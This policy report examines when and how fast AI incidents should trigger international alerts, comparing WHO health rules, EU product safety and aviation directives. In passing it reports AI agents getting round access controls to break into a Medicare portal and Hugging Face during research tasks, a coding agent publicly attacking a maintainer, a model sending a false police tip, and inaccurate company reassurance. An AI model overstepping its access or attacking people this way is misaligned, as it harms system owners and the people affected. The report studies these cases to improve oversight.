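### How consistently officials apply the questions

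Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent short descriptions of ten fictitious events to the International Health Regulations (IHR) focal points of 193 countries. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 focal points replied. Seven outside experts judged the same events, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

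The experts considered five of the ten events notifiable, and for these a median of 82% of countries agreed. For the four events that the experts would not have notified, a median of 51% agreed, about what random guessing would produce. The experts were split on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which 78% of countries would have notified.

About 64% of the focal points also broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, which affected 15% of all assessments. Breaking the rule seems to have helped. The typical focal point correctly dismissed two of the four events that did not need a notification. If everyone had followed the rule strictly, that number would have fallen to one, and focal points would not have been significantly better at catching the events that did need a notification.

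Countries had the most trouble judging international spread. On ten occasions fewer than 60% of them agreed about one of the four questions, and five of those occasions concerned spread. This is a bad sign for AI alerts, because the main reason to send one is that a failure might recur abroad. Focal points that had used Annex 2 more often also agreed more with the experts, so practice probably helps, but users of an AI alert system would start without any.

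The exercise had no real consequences, and Haustein and colleagues suspect that some officials over-notified because it looked more responsible. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used real events instead. An investigator applied Annex 2 to 175 past events involving new, resurgent or drug-resistant infections, using only information available at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

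The experts picked out 46 events, and Annex 2 would have caught 44 of them, giving it a sensitivity (the share of real dangers it catches) of about 96%. But it would also have required notifications for 80 of the other 129 events, so its specificity (the share of harmless events it leaves alone) was only 38%. Only about a third of the notifications would have turned out to matter. The investigator's answers on seriousness matched the experts' hindsight only half the time, compared with 81% for spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. So the spread question, which divided the focal points in the survey, worked fairly well when one careful person applied it.

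Annex 2 also seems less suited to events other than infectious disease. For *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 focal points, and 77% said they always or usually used the annex to assess potential emergencies. Some 84% found it fully relevant to SARS, but only about 45% found it fully relevant to chemical contamination. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. If an AI agreement copied the annex's four questions, officials would still need worked examples of AI failures to apply them consistently.

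### Serious risk in products, unsafe conditions in aircraft

Safety Gate's main trigger is a "serious risk", which EU law defines as a risk considered, after an assessment, to need rapid intervention by the authorities, even if its effects are not immediate (EUR-Lex, 2026). This definition is nearly circular, since it requires authorities to act quickly when quick action is needed. In practice, what counts as serious depends on the assessment method, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) sets out. New criteria have applied since December 2024, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) keeps a similar method for continuity.

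An assessor first imagines how the product could injure somebody and rates the injury on a four-level scale. The lowest level covers injuries that normally heal completely, and the highest covers death or a permanent disability of more than about 10%. The assessor then estimates how likely the accident is, and looks up the severity and likelihood in a table that rates the risk as low, medium, high or serious. If a product could cause several kinds of accident, it gets the highest of their risk ratings.

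One of the Commission's examples is a hammer with a weak head and a weak grip. If the head shatters, a piece could fly into the user's eye. Suppose the head has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking during the hammer's life, a piece then hits the user 1 time in 10, a third of those hits are to the face or head, and a twentieth of those are to an eye. The combined chance is 1 in 6,000. Losing the sight of one eye is a level 3 injury, which at that probability is a high risk in the table, one step below serious. Now suppose the grip breaks and bruises a hand in 1 hammer out of 20. This is far more likely, but a bruise is only a level 1 injury, so the risk is medium. The hammer therefore counts as a high risk, and the authority may tell other countries about it through Safety Gate but does not have to.

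The calculation is less exact than it looks. The probability levels in the table are a factor of ten apart, so an assessor who thinks the head is almost certain to break would rate the hammer one level higher, which would make the risk serious. The Commission accepts that assessors may reach different conclusions, and advises them to write down each step so that they can find where they disagree, which a yes or no answer alone would not show. It also advises them to repeat the calculation with higher and lower values to see how far the answer depends on guesses.

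Aviation uses a different test. Under US regulations, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product, such as an aircraft or an engine, that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. The EU's rule is nearly the same. Neither rule requires an accident, and the focus on other products of the same design separates problems that call for a warning from those that only need a repair. If somebody dropped a tool on one wing, the airline only needs to fix that wing. But if a crack comes from the way the wing carries its load, every operator of the type needs to know.

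The FAA acts before it is certain that other aircraft share a defect. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The next day, before investigators had established the cause, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. It also estimates some risks numerically, as it did for the 737 MAX after the first of its two crashes, but it must still judge whether the legal test for acting is met.

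For AI, the second half of the test mainly helps locate a fault. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice because the hospital loaded the wrong documents into it, the warning can stay within the hospital. If the model itself causes the error, everyone who uses that version of the model needs the warning.

### What each kind of trigger misses

A fixed list is the fastest trigger and the hardest to argue with, because nobody has to decide whether a listed disease such as smallpox is serious. But it misses whatever its drafters did not think of, and Covid-19 was on nobody's list in December 2019. A list of AI dangers written a few years ago would probably have included help with biological weapons, but it might well have left out an AI agent that enters a government's computers because it cannot find some statistics.

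Questions can catch new dangers, but countries looking at the same facts can disagree on the answers, as half of them did about the milder events in the survey. Questions also make it easy for an official who would rather not send a warning to decide that nothing "unusual" has happened.

Calculating risk lets assessors compare a toy with a heater, but someone has to estimate the probabilities. For a kind of AI failure that has happened twice, any estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The Commission warns assessors not to treat a clean accident record as evidence of low risk, and this matters even more for a model released last month. The method also considers only the worst scenario and does not add risks together. That is reasonable for a hammer, since an assessor could invent hundreds of scenarios, but it means that a million small harms from a chatbot may never be rated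 as a serious risk.

In practice, the older systems mix lists, questions and calculation. The IHR combine a list with questions. Safety Gate uses calculation, but since 2024 its rules have also let authorities presume a serious risk, without a separate assessment each time, where good evidence about certain products or situations already exists. A sensible AI trigger would probably start with a short list and use questions for the rest, with calculation only for failures frequent enough to be counted.

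### An eight-part test for AI incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a test of roughly this kind. An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal a model's parameters, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
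4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a scale of five levels?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done irreversible damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries share?

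The three possible outcomes are "escalate", meaning countries need to coordinate a response; "alert", meaning they should share information or offer support; and "discard", meaning no international step is necessary. Both "escalate" and "alert" would involve a cross-border alert in the ordinary sense.

Gomez and colleagues then applied the test to ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate": a spying campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code; the use of xAI's Grok to mass-produce sexualized images of real people; psychological harm among chatbot users; influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence; and a network of more than 280 websites that seeded AI training data with Russian propaganda. Two came out as "alert". One was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and the other was a coding agent that publicly attacked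 a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The test ruled out three cases. Indian authorities had stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets fell under the military exclusion. In the third case, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it.

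The ricin case shows a problem with making AI's role the first test for an alert, since whether AI caused an event is often the last fact anyone establishes. The IHR, by contrast, explicitly include events of unknown cause. A government that suspects an AI model helped a poisoner would surely want to ask other governments whether they have seen anything similar well before it can prove the connection.

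Existing laws can fail to detect serious AI problems. Laws that require a report only after harm occurs are poorly suited to developers, because a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but will not see what that person does next. Laws that treat each incident separately miss harms that accumulate. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would have shown an assessor that the problem was international. Some thresholds are also impractical. A company can hardly work out overnight whether it has infringed EU fundamental rights law, while California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is clear but very high. The EU's rules for financial firms offer a middle course, with several measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

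Some harms occur continuously. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that figure were enough to trigger an alert, there would be one every week. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed it. An abnormal rise in the rate of harm would then trigger an alert. This requires agreed categories and continuous data, but AI companies currently publish only occasional snapshots.

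A trigger works only if the person applying it has the facts. Developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. But in the Russian cases, intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors found the pattern, and no developer's records would have revealed it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, therefore recommend working out who can observe each stage of an incident before defining the trigger.

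The evidence for the test is limited, since its designers applied it themselves, to ten incidents. They report that the Grok and chatbot cases escalated once they pooled the individual harms, yet neither case reached the required severity in any single category on the scale, so the result seems to have depended partly on judgment. They also chose cases from known areas of high risk, and most were already notorious. Such cases can show which dangers the test would miss, but very little about how many trivial events it would flag. The study of 175 outbreaks measured both kinds of error.

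### Reporting whatever weakens a safety case

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes instead that a developer be required to write a "national security case" before releasing a leading model. This safety case would be a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The developer would then have to tell a government agency about any event that weakens one of the claims.

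Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person who is not a hacker to attack critical infrastructure. It then finds the model coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is wrong, so the event is reportable even if the attack doesn't cut the power. Ortega contrasts this test with the OECD's, which asks whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm. An engineer on night duty who knows nothing about water treatment may not be able to say what an attack on a water plant could plausibly lead to, but can check an event against a written claim.

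A safety case would give a general-purpose model something like an aircraft's certified standard. It would also cover more than accidents, because a new test result can weaken one of its claims as much as an attack can.

Because the company writes its own trigger, a developer that claims little will have little to report. Ortega recognizes this and suggests that the government review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But it is harder to say what would weaken a broad claim, and Ortega does not set a standard of evidence. The proposal also covers only publicly released models. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents would not have been covered because they were internal, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

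Safety cases work better as a trigger for reports to the home state than for alerts between countries. Two companies with different safety cases would report different events, and a foreign government would not know what either had promised to report unless it could read the cases.

### When nothing has happened yet

Dangerous capabilities need their own trigger. Even the eight-part test, which allows escalation before harm, is meant for assistance that a developer observes in actual use, so it does not settle what to do about a laboratory result.

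Product authorities routinely judge products that have not yet hurt anyone, but they have better instruments than AI testers do. Under one toy standard, a toy for children under three fails if any part fits entirely inside a small cylinder, whichever country tests it. No comparable test exists for hacking skill. A model may fail a task when testers simply ask it to try, and succeed when they give it better tools, more time or fewer safeguards, so a score alone is a poor trigger. One of the better measures is an uplift study, which compares how well novices do with and without the model. Even then, a negative result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

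A capability also rarely stays with one company. Epoch AI estimates that even Claude Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. A capability in one leading model therefore suggests that others will gain it too, whereas a crack in a Boeing wing implies nothing about an Airbus. The warning has to cover a class of models, including some that don't exist yet.

Issuing one alert per model would be wasteful, since each rival that caught up would set off another. The first alert should come when a model first shows the capability under stated test conditions. A second would be worth sending when an open-weight model reaches the same level, because no company can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Between the two alerts, other countries can repair their software or tighten controls on dangerous materials, which is about all they can do about a model they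 do not control.

### Near misses and the flood of reports

Other dangerous industries routinely report near misses. Ortega describes a US nuclear plant that notified its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent. American laboratories must report an escaped organism even if no one came close to falling ill. According to EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, European aviation authorities score an occurrence partly by how many people could have died, so a narrow escape can rank above an accident with a few injuries.

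The argument for doing the same with AI is strong because serious incidents are still rare, and near misses would provide many more chances to learn. Luck often makes the difference between a near miss and a serious incident. OpenAI's agents tried to get around access controls at an Australian statistics agency and failed, while a similar attempt at the Medicare portal succeeded. Yet Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses.

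The objection is that there would be too many reports. NASA's confidential aviation reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and there are far fewer aircraft than AI agents. OpenAI said its review of its records covered "billions" of runs. If one run in a million contained a near miss, an invented but modest figure, a single company would file 1,000 reports for every billion runs.

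The solution is to separate reports from alerts. Companies could report near misses to their home state, in batches and in a standard form, and the home state would alert other countries only if a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems share. This is the eighth criterion of Gomez and colleagues, and it is much the same as the aviation test of whether other products of the same design may have the same problem. It relies heavily on the home state's judgment and staffing, and the home state may consider a weakness local when other countries would not.

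### Two cases through the four questions

In an AI version of Annex 2, "spread" could mean that the same failure could occur in other countries, and "restrictions" could mean that foreign governments might limit use of the model. Based on the facts OpenAI has published, the Medicare incident would be assessed as follows.

- **Is it serious?** This is doubtful. Nobody has shown that any patient came to harm. But the agent retrieved credentials and internal files, which could have led to something worse.
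- **Is it unusual?** Yes. A model with a routine research task got into non-public data on a foreign government's server, and nobody had told it to.
- **Could it spread?** Yes. Other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face the following month, and an agent looking for data could meet a similar obstacle in any country.
- **Might it lead to restrictions?** Possibly, but in August 2026, when OpenAI's security team documented the incident, this would have been a guess.

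An alert is due when two answers are clearly yes. Unlike the state laws and the EU's AI Act, this test doesn't require anyone to decide first how serious the incident was. The Medicare incident would score very low on Safety Gate's injury scale because nobody was likely to get hurt.

This result could easily change, though. The Record found that the portal had let guests send queries since 2025. If everything the agent did was open to any visitor, the second answer changes to no, leaving only one yes, and the official waits for more information. An alert could have gone out in August and proved unnecessary in October.

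Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can discover and exploit flaws in the control software of water plants. The testers had switched off its safeguards and given it specialist tools, and nobody outside the company has access to it. The potential impact is clearly serious, and the finding is unusual if no earlier model could do this. Those two answers are enough for an alert, however the official answers the other questions.

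The risk of spread is hard to judge here. The model is locked away, so nothing can spread this week, and Haustein and colleagues observe that WHO's examples suggest that only an imminent risk counts. But rivals may have the same ability within the year. An AI version of Annex 2 would have to say how far ahead officials should look. Otherwise they could miss the danger later. By the time a fourth company's model can attack water plants, the ability is no longer unusual, so the alert depends on officials recognizing that it has spread.

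### Why most alerts would be false alarms

Both cases qualify easily, and so would many others that come to nothing. How many depends less on the quality of the test than on how rare real dangers are. Let *p* be the share of reports that truly deserve an alert, *s* the sensitivity of the test and *c* its specificity. The share of alerts that are justified is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

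The numbers in the following table are invented, except for the 38% specificity and the 26% share of real dangers, which come from Edelstein and colleagues. In each row, a home state receives 10,000 reports a year, and its test catches 95% of the real dangers.

| Reports that deserve an alert | Specificity | Justified alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 (26%) | 38% | 2,470 | 4,588 | 35% |
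| 100 (1%) | 38% | 95 | 6,138 | 1.5% |
| 100 (1%) | 90% | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 100 (1%) | 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

When a quarter of the events are real dangers, as in the outbreak study, a third of a crude test's alerts are correct. If only 1% of events are real dangers, more than 98% of the same test's alerts are false. At that rate, even a test that correctly dismisses 99 out of 100 harmless reports produces about as many false alarms as correct alerts. Adding near misses would lower the share of real dangers further, which is another reason to keep most of them as reports rather than alerts.

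WHO has been able to tolerate low specificity because it receives few notifications. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* reports that the United States had just 24 events on WHO's secure website by December 2011, more than four years after the rules took effect. Edelstein and colleagues think the trade-off is worthwhile at that volume, since missing a real emergency does far more harm than a wasted notification, but they warn that low specificity could become a problem if countries used Annex 2 more. An AI alert system could face this problem because AI companies could generate 24 reports in a morning.

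A second check would make alerts much more reliable. If another team reviewed the 1,085 alerts in the third row with an equally good and fully independent test, about 90 real ones and 99 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be justified. The second check would also delay alerts and miss about five more real dangers. If both teams rely on the same account from the same company, their checks aren't independent, and the second team will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

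The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what people do in response to an alert. A confidential message asking a contact point to search its server logs for a certain pattern takes a few hours to act on, and may be worth sending even if nine out of ten such searches find nothing. A public warning that leads hospitals to switch off a system should be much more likely to be correct.

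## How quickly do warnings arrive, and where is time lost?

The time between the start of a danger and the first useful response has five parts. Detection lasts until somebody notices the problem, assessment until somebody decides that it deserves a warning, and reporting until the warning goes out. Receipt lasts until the warning reaches somebody who can act on it, and action until the corrective measure is in place. When a warning travels from a company to its home state and on to other countries, assessment, reporting and receipt repeat at each step.

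Most legal deadlines apply to reporting, which is rarely where the time goes.

### When each clock starts

Under Article 6 of the IHR, in the amended text on file at the Council of the EU, a country must notify WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing the event. A health ministry can therefore meet the deadline even if an outbreak spread unnoticed for two months before its experts assessed it using the Annex 2 flowchart.

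Annex 1 covers part of the earlier period. Under the text that WHO (2024) sent to governments, every country should be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Together, the two rules allow three days between a report reaching the capital and a notification to WHO. They do not limit the time a village clinic takes to notice that something is wrong.

When WHO asks a country to verify a report from another source, Article 10 gives the country 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has, even if it is still assessing the report. WHO must inform other countries "as soon as possible", but has no fixed deadline.

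The rules for products and aircraft have similar gaps:

| Who must act | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Country, assessing an urgent event (IHR) | 48 hours | A report reaches the national authorities |
| Country, notifying WHO (IHR) | 24 hours | The country has assessed the event |
| Country, answering WHO (IHR) | 24 hours | WHO asks for verification |
| Company with a dangerous product (EU) | Immediately | The company considers the product dangerous |
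| National authority, using Safety Gate (2019 guidelines) | 10 days, or 3 in an emergency | The authority adopts a measure, or learns of a voluntary one |
| Aircraft manufacturer (United States) | 24 hours | The manufacturer determines that a reportable defect has occurred |
| Aviation organization (EU) | 72 hours | The organization becomes aware of the occurrence |
| Airline, obeying an airworthiness directive | Set in each directive | The directive takes effect |

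Several of these deadlines start only when the organization that has to meet them decides it has something to report. An American manufacturer that spends six weeks deciding whether a defect is reportable, and then reports it within the hour, has met its 24-hour deadline. A regulator can argue that the company should have decided sooner, but only after the delay has happened.

Safety Gate's time limit for authorities starts especially late, because a notification normally describes a measure that somebody has already taken. By then an inspector has found the product, a laboratory has often tested it, and the authority has made its decision. Later steps are faster. For example, an online marketplace in the EU has two working days to remove a listing after an authority orders it to.

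There is little systematic evidence on how long dangerous products stay on sale before an alert, partly because nobody records when the danger began. The delay can be very long. Fisher-Price recalled its Rock 'n Play infant sleeper in the United States in April 2019, ten years after launching it, and by then more than 30 babies had died in the sleepers. A deadline for passing on recall notices would not have shortened that delay much, because the delay came before the recall.

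### How long outbreaks take to surface

Epidemiologists have measured these delays better than anyone else. Chan and colleagues (2010) studied 281 outbreaks that WHO verified between 1996 and 2009. From the start of an outbreak, it took a median of 23 days for anyone to discover it and 32 days for anyone to make it public.

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the series to 347 outbreaks. They took the outbreaks from WHO's public notices and left out single cases, seasonal diseases, food poisoning and laboratory accidents. They dated the start of each outbreak from the first patient's symptoms or first visit to a doctor. For the later milestones, they searched three services that collect news stories, official statements and reports from doctors.

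| Milestone | Median days since the outbreak began |
|---|---|
| Somebody discovers the outbreak | 20 |
| Somebody makes it public | 32 |
| A laboratory confirms the disease | 36 |
| WHO publishes a notice | 49 |

The public news typically came a few days before the laboratory result, so waiting for confirmation would have delayed many of these warnings. Speed also varied by region, with discovery taking a median of 27 days and publication 43 in Africa, compared with 5 and 19 in WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China, Japan and Australia.

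Discovery of outbreaks sped up by about 5.5% a year over the period, but publication sped up by only 2.5%. An average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days before 2007, and none did after that.

The SARS epidemic of 2003 and the spread of the internet may explain more of the improvement in outbreak discovery than the current IHR, which took effect in June 2007. At any given moment after that date, an undiscovered outbreak was about 84% more likely to come to light than before it. But when Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other years as the dividing line, they found the largest improvement around 2005, two years before the rules applied. The time to publication, which the IHR might have been expected to shorten, did not change significantly in 2007.

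All these delay figures are probably too low, because the data include only outbreaks that WHO eventually published a notice about. They leave out outbreaks that ended without anyone reporting them, which would have had the longest delays.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

Public health experts proposed the 7-1-7 target in July 2021, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of Liberia. Under this target, health workers should detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day of detection, and have the early response in place within seven days of notification.

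The first 7-1-7 period starts when the danger emerges, unlike any of the legal deadlines. For a disease that is new to an area, the date of emergence is the day the first known patient developed symptoms, according to *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, which applied the target at a Ugandan border crossing. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above a preset level. Officials can often work out these dates only in hindsight, so 7-1-7 can be used to review performance but would not work as a legal deadline.

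The largest recent evaluation, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, covers 1,435 events in Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. Health workers met the detection target in 85% of the events with usable dates, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%. Only half of the events met all three targets. The median delay was zero days for detection and notification, and two days for response.

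This is mostly because the success rates multiply. If the three steps were independent, the share of events that passed all of them would be 0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83, or about 52%. With five steps that each succeeded 85% of the time, the share would be only 44%. An AI alert system could therefore perform well at every office and still fail more often than it succeeds.

Thai officials did best with diseases they class as dangerous or emerging, except in detecting them. They notified the authorities on time in 90% of these events and responded on time in 99%, but detected only 71% on time. Detection took a median of five days. Health workers seem to act very quickly once they recognize a frightening disease, but take longer to recognize it. However, the dates were incomplete for about two-fifths of all events, and those events may also have been handled badly.

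*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviewed past events in five countries and found a similar pattern, with medians of six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for response. Only a minority of events met all three targets. Most bottlenecks were local, often in the clinics and hospitals where patients first arrive.

### The first weeks of Covid-19

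The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reconstructed the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). The main dates are these:

- First half of December 2019: the first known patients fall ill in Wuhan, China.
- Late December: doctors notice a cluster of unexplained pneumonia and send samples for genetic sequencing.
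- December 30: Wuhan's health commission sends urgent notices about the cluster to the city's hospitals.
- December 31: news of the notices spreads online, and WHO learns of the outbreak from public sources.
- January 1, 2020: WHO asks China to verify the reports.
- January 3: China replies with details of 44 cases.
- January 5: WHO alerts all countries.
- January 13: Thailand confirms the first case outside China.
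- January 20: Chinese officials confirm that the virus passes from person to person.
- January 22 and 23: WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree.
- January 30: WHO declares an international emergency.

China took two days to answer WHO, although the IHR allow one, and some of the earlier delay may have been deliberate. But only six days passed between the notices to Wuhan's hospitals and the alert to every government. Meeting every deadline would have saved perhaps two or three of those days. The delay was much longer for SARS, at 87 days. China's health ministry told WHO about that disease on February 11, 2003, and later dated the outbreak to the previous November 16, as *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* notes.

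The longer delays came before and after those six days. The virus had about three weeks to spread before the hospital notices. WHO declared an emergency 25 days after the alert, though the Panel thought it could have done so at the January 22 meeting. The Panel described February as a lost month, in which most governments had the warning but waited to see what would happen.

A faster alert may also come too late to stop the danger. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* examines the 2009 influenza pandemic, whose early cases appeared in Mexico and California. Testing the Californian samples more urgently might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to April 18. By then, Easter travelers had carried the virus throughout Mexico and the United States and containment was already unlikely, though the extra week would still have helped hospitals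 order supplies.

### The A320 software directive

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without pilot input. The movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary American data relayed by France's accident investigation agency, BEA, in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The pilots diverted to Tampa.

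Detection was immediate, and mechanics soon suspected one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the moving surfaces that tilt the aircraft. By November 5, they had replaced the unit and the aircraft was flying again, as AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported. Airbus and the investigators still had to find out whether other aircraft had the same weakness, and they sent the computers to France, where the manufacturer, Thales, examined them.

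Twenty-nine days after the flight, on November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need, and sent airlines a notice asking them to act at once. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) reported that the recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the global A320 fleet. The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The directive allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

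By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work (Airbus, 2025). So assessment took about four weeks, reporting and receipt took hours, and action took roughly three days.

The last step was quick mainly because the remedy already existed. For newer aircraft, it essentially meant reversing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. The American authorities estimated three hours of labor per aircraft, costing $255 plus any parts.

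Regulators had also prepared the legal side in advance. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) told US airlines to comply with the European directive, with a handful of exceptions, so the FAA had little to write itself. The agency skipped the usual public consultation and sent the order on November 28 to every American owner and operator it knew of. The order bound each of them on receipt, more than five weeks before it appeared in the official gazette. It covered 2,007 aircraft on the American register, of which about 550 might need work.

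The airlines didn't have to weigh the evidence either, because the directive specified the part, the replacement and the deadline. A vaguer warning about solar radiation would have left hundreds of engineering departments to make their own assessments, and some would not have finished by January.

A hosted AI model could go back to an earlier version even faster than an A320, if the developer has kept one without the same fault. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't do this for everyone, because each person who downloaded the model would have to make the change.

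### Where the time goes in an AI incident

OpenAI's Medicare incident in Australia is the AI case with the best-documented delays.

| Part of the delay | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Detection: from the breach to OpenAI's written record of it | About 54 days |
| Assessment and reporting by OpenAI | 29 days |
| Receipt: from OpenAI's email to the officials responsible for AI and national cybersecurity | 9 days |
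| Action: from the email to the first repairs | About 4 days |

The agency's technicians began repairing their server before the news reached senior officials, because they could start as soon as they had read the email. Even so, they did not read it for a day and a half. According to Information Age, the agency had a security center that worked around the clock, but the inbox that received the warning was checked only once a day.

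If Australia had had a 72-hour reporting law, with a clock that started when the company became aware of the breach, OpenAI would have had to write by August 15 at the latest. That would have saved up to 26 of the 92 days it took for news of the breach to reach senior officials. A 15-day deadline would have saved 14. If the clock had started only when the company finished its inquiry, as it might under a law that depends on the company's own findings, the law might have saved no time.

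No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days it took to detect the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident prompted the company to search its old logs. Anthropic also took about two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In both cases, the company's records probably contained the evidence from the first day.

Regular log searches would shorten delays. If a company searches all its logs every *T* days, and incidents can happen on any day, the time between an incident and the next search is *T*/2 days on average. That is about 15 days for monthly searches and three and a half for weekly ones. Continuous monitoring could reduce the delay to minutes for the kinds of behavior it covers.

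But people find only what they think to look for. Before the Hugging Face breach, few people would have checked a research task's records for signs of a break-in. This is one of the best arguments for early alerts between countries, because other developers and governments can learn from an alert about one incident what to search for. Even a warning that comes too late to help the first victim can help others detect the next case weeks sooner.

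Developers will not detect everything themselves. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes a closed meeting in December 2025, where 36 experts from 12 countries found that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. All three tend to be slow. A lawsuit usually begins long after the harm, and a journalist needs a source.

The same meeting identified the division of information between companies as a cause of slow assessment, one that aviation mostly avoids. The developer knows how the model works, while the business that built it into a product sees what happens to users, and their contracts typically prevent each from seeing the other's data. When something goes wrong, each can plausibly blame the other's part of the system. Investigators often can't tell which model was involved, how it had been modified or where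 else it was running. In the A320 case, by contrast, within weeks investigators had the flight recorders and the suspect computer and were working with its manufacturer.

Dangerous capabilities have an even longer first stage. A model may have a hacking skill for months before a tester happens to ask for it in the right way, so nobody can say when the detection period began. Officials can measure the time between the first convincing test result and the first warning, but a company can extend that time almost indefinitely by repeating the test to be sure.

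### A short first notice, then updates

OpenAI waited 29 days because it wanted to give the Australian agencies a complete account. One remedy is to require a short notice almost at once and the details later. The EU's NIS2 directive already does this for cyberattacks. A company in an important sector must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month after that. The early warning has to indicate, where applicable, whether the incident might affect other countries. Under the IHR, a country similarly notifies WHO first and then keeps sending details, such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths, as they come in.

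An early notice will contain more errors, and the A320 case suggests what kind. Airbus revised its notice to airlines on the day of issue and again the next day to clarify which aircraft the problem affected. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, then refined the definition of a faulty computer and allowed additional replacements. It went through two weeks of public consultation in April and took effect almost eight months after the emergency version. If EASA had waited for the better text, thousands of aircraft would have flown with the suspect software for those eight months.

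The cause Airbus gave may have been wrong, or at least incomplete. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings*, an industry newsletter, found no intense solar radiation in the records for October 30, and a strong burst two weeks later apparently upset no aircraft. EASA described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The instruction to airlines didn't depend on knowing what had triggered the problem. If the new software was the weak point, going back to the old version removed the danger.

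False reassurance is a worse error. In mid-January 2020, WHO passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the new virus spread between people. Less than a week later, China confirmed that it did. OpenAI similarly told Australia by email that it had no evidence its agent had accessed credentials, but the company's later account contradicted this. OpenAI had investigated for 29 days before sending the email, and it was still wrong on the point that mattered most to the people responsible for the server. A first notice would do less damage if it described what the sender had observed, listed what they had not yet checked, and left reassurance for later.

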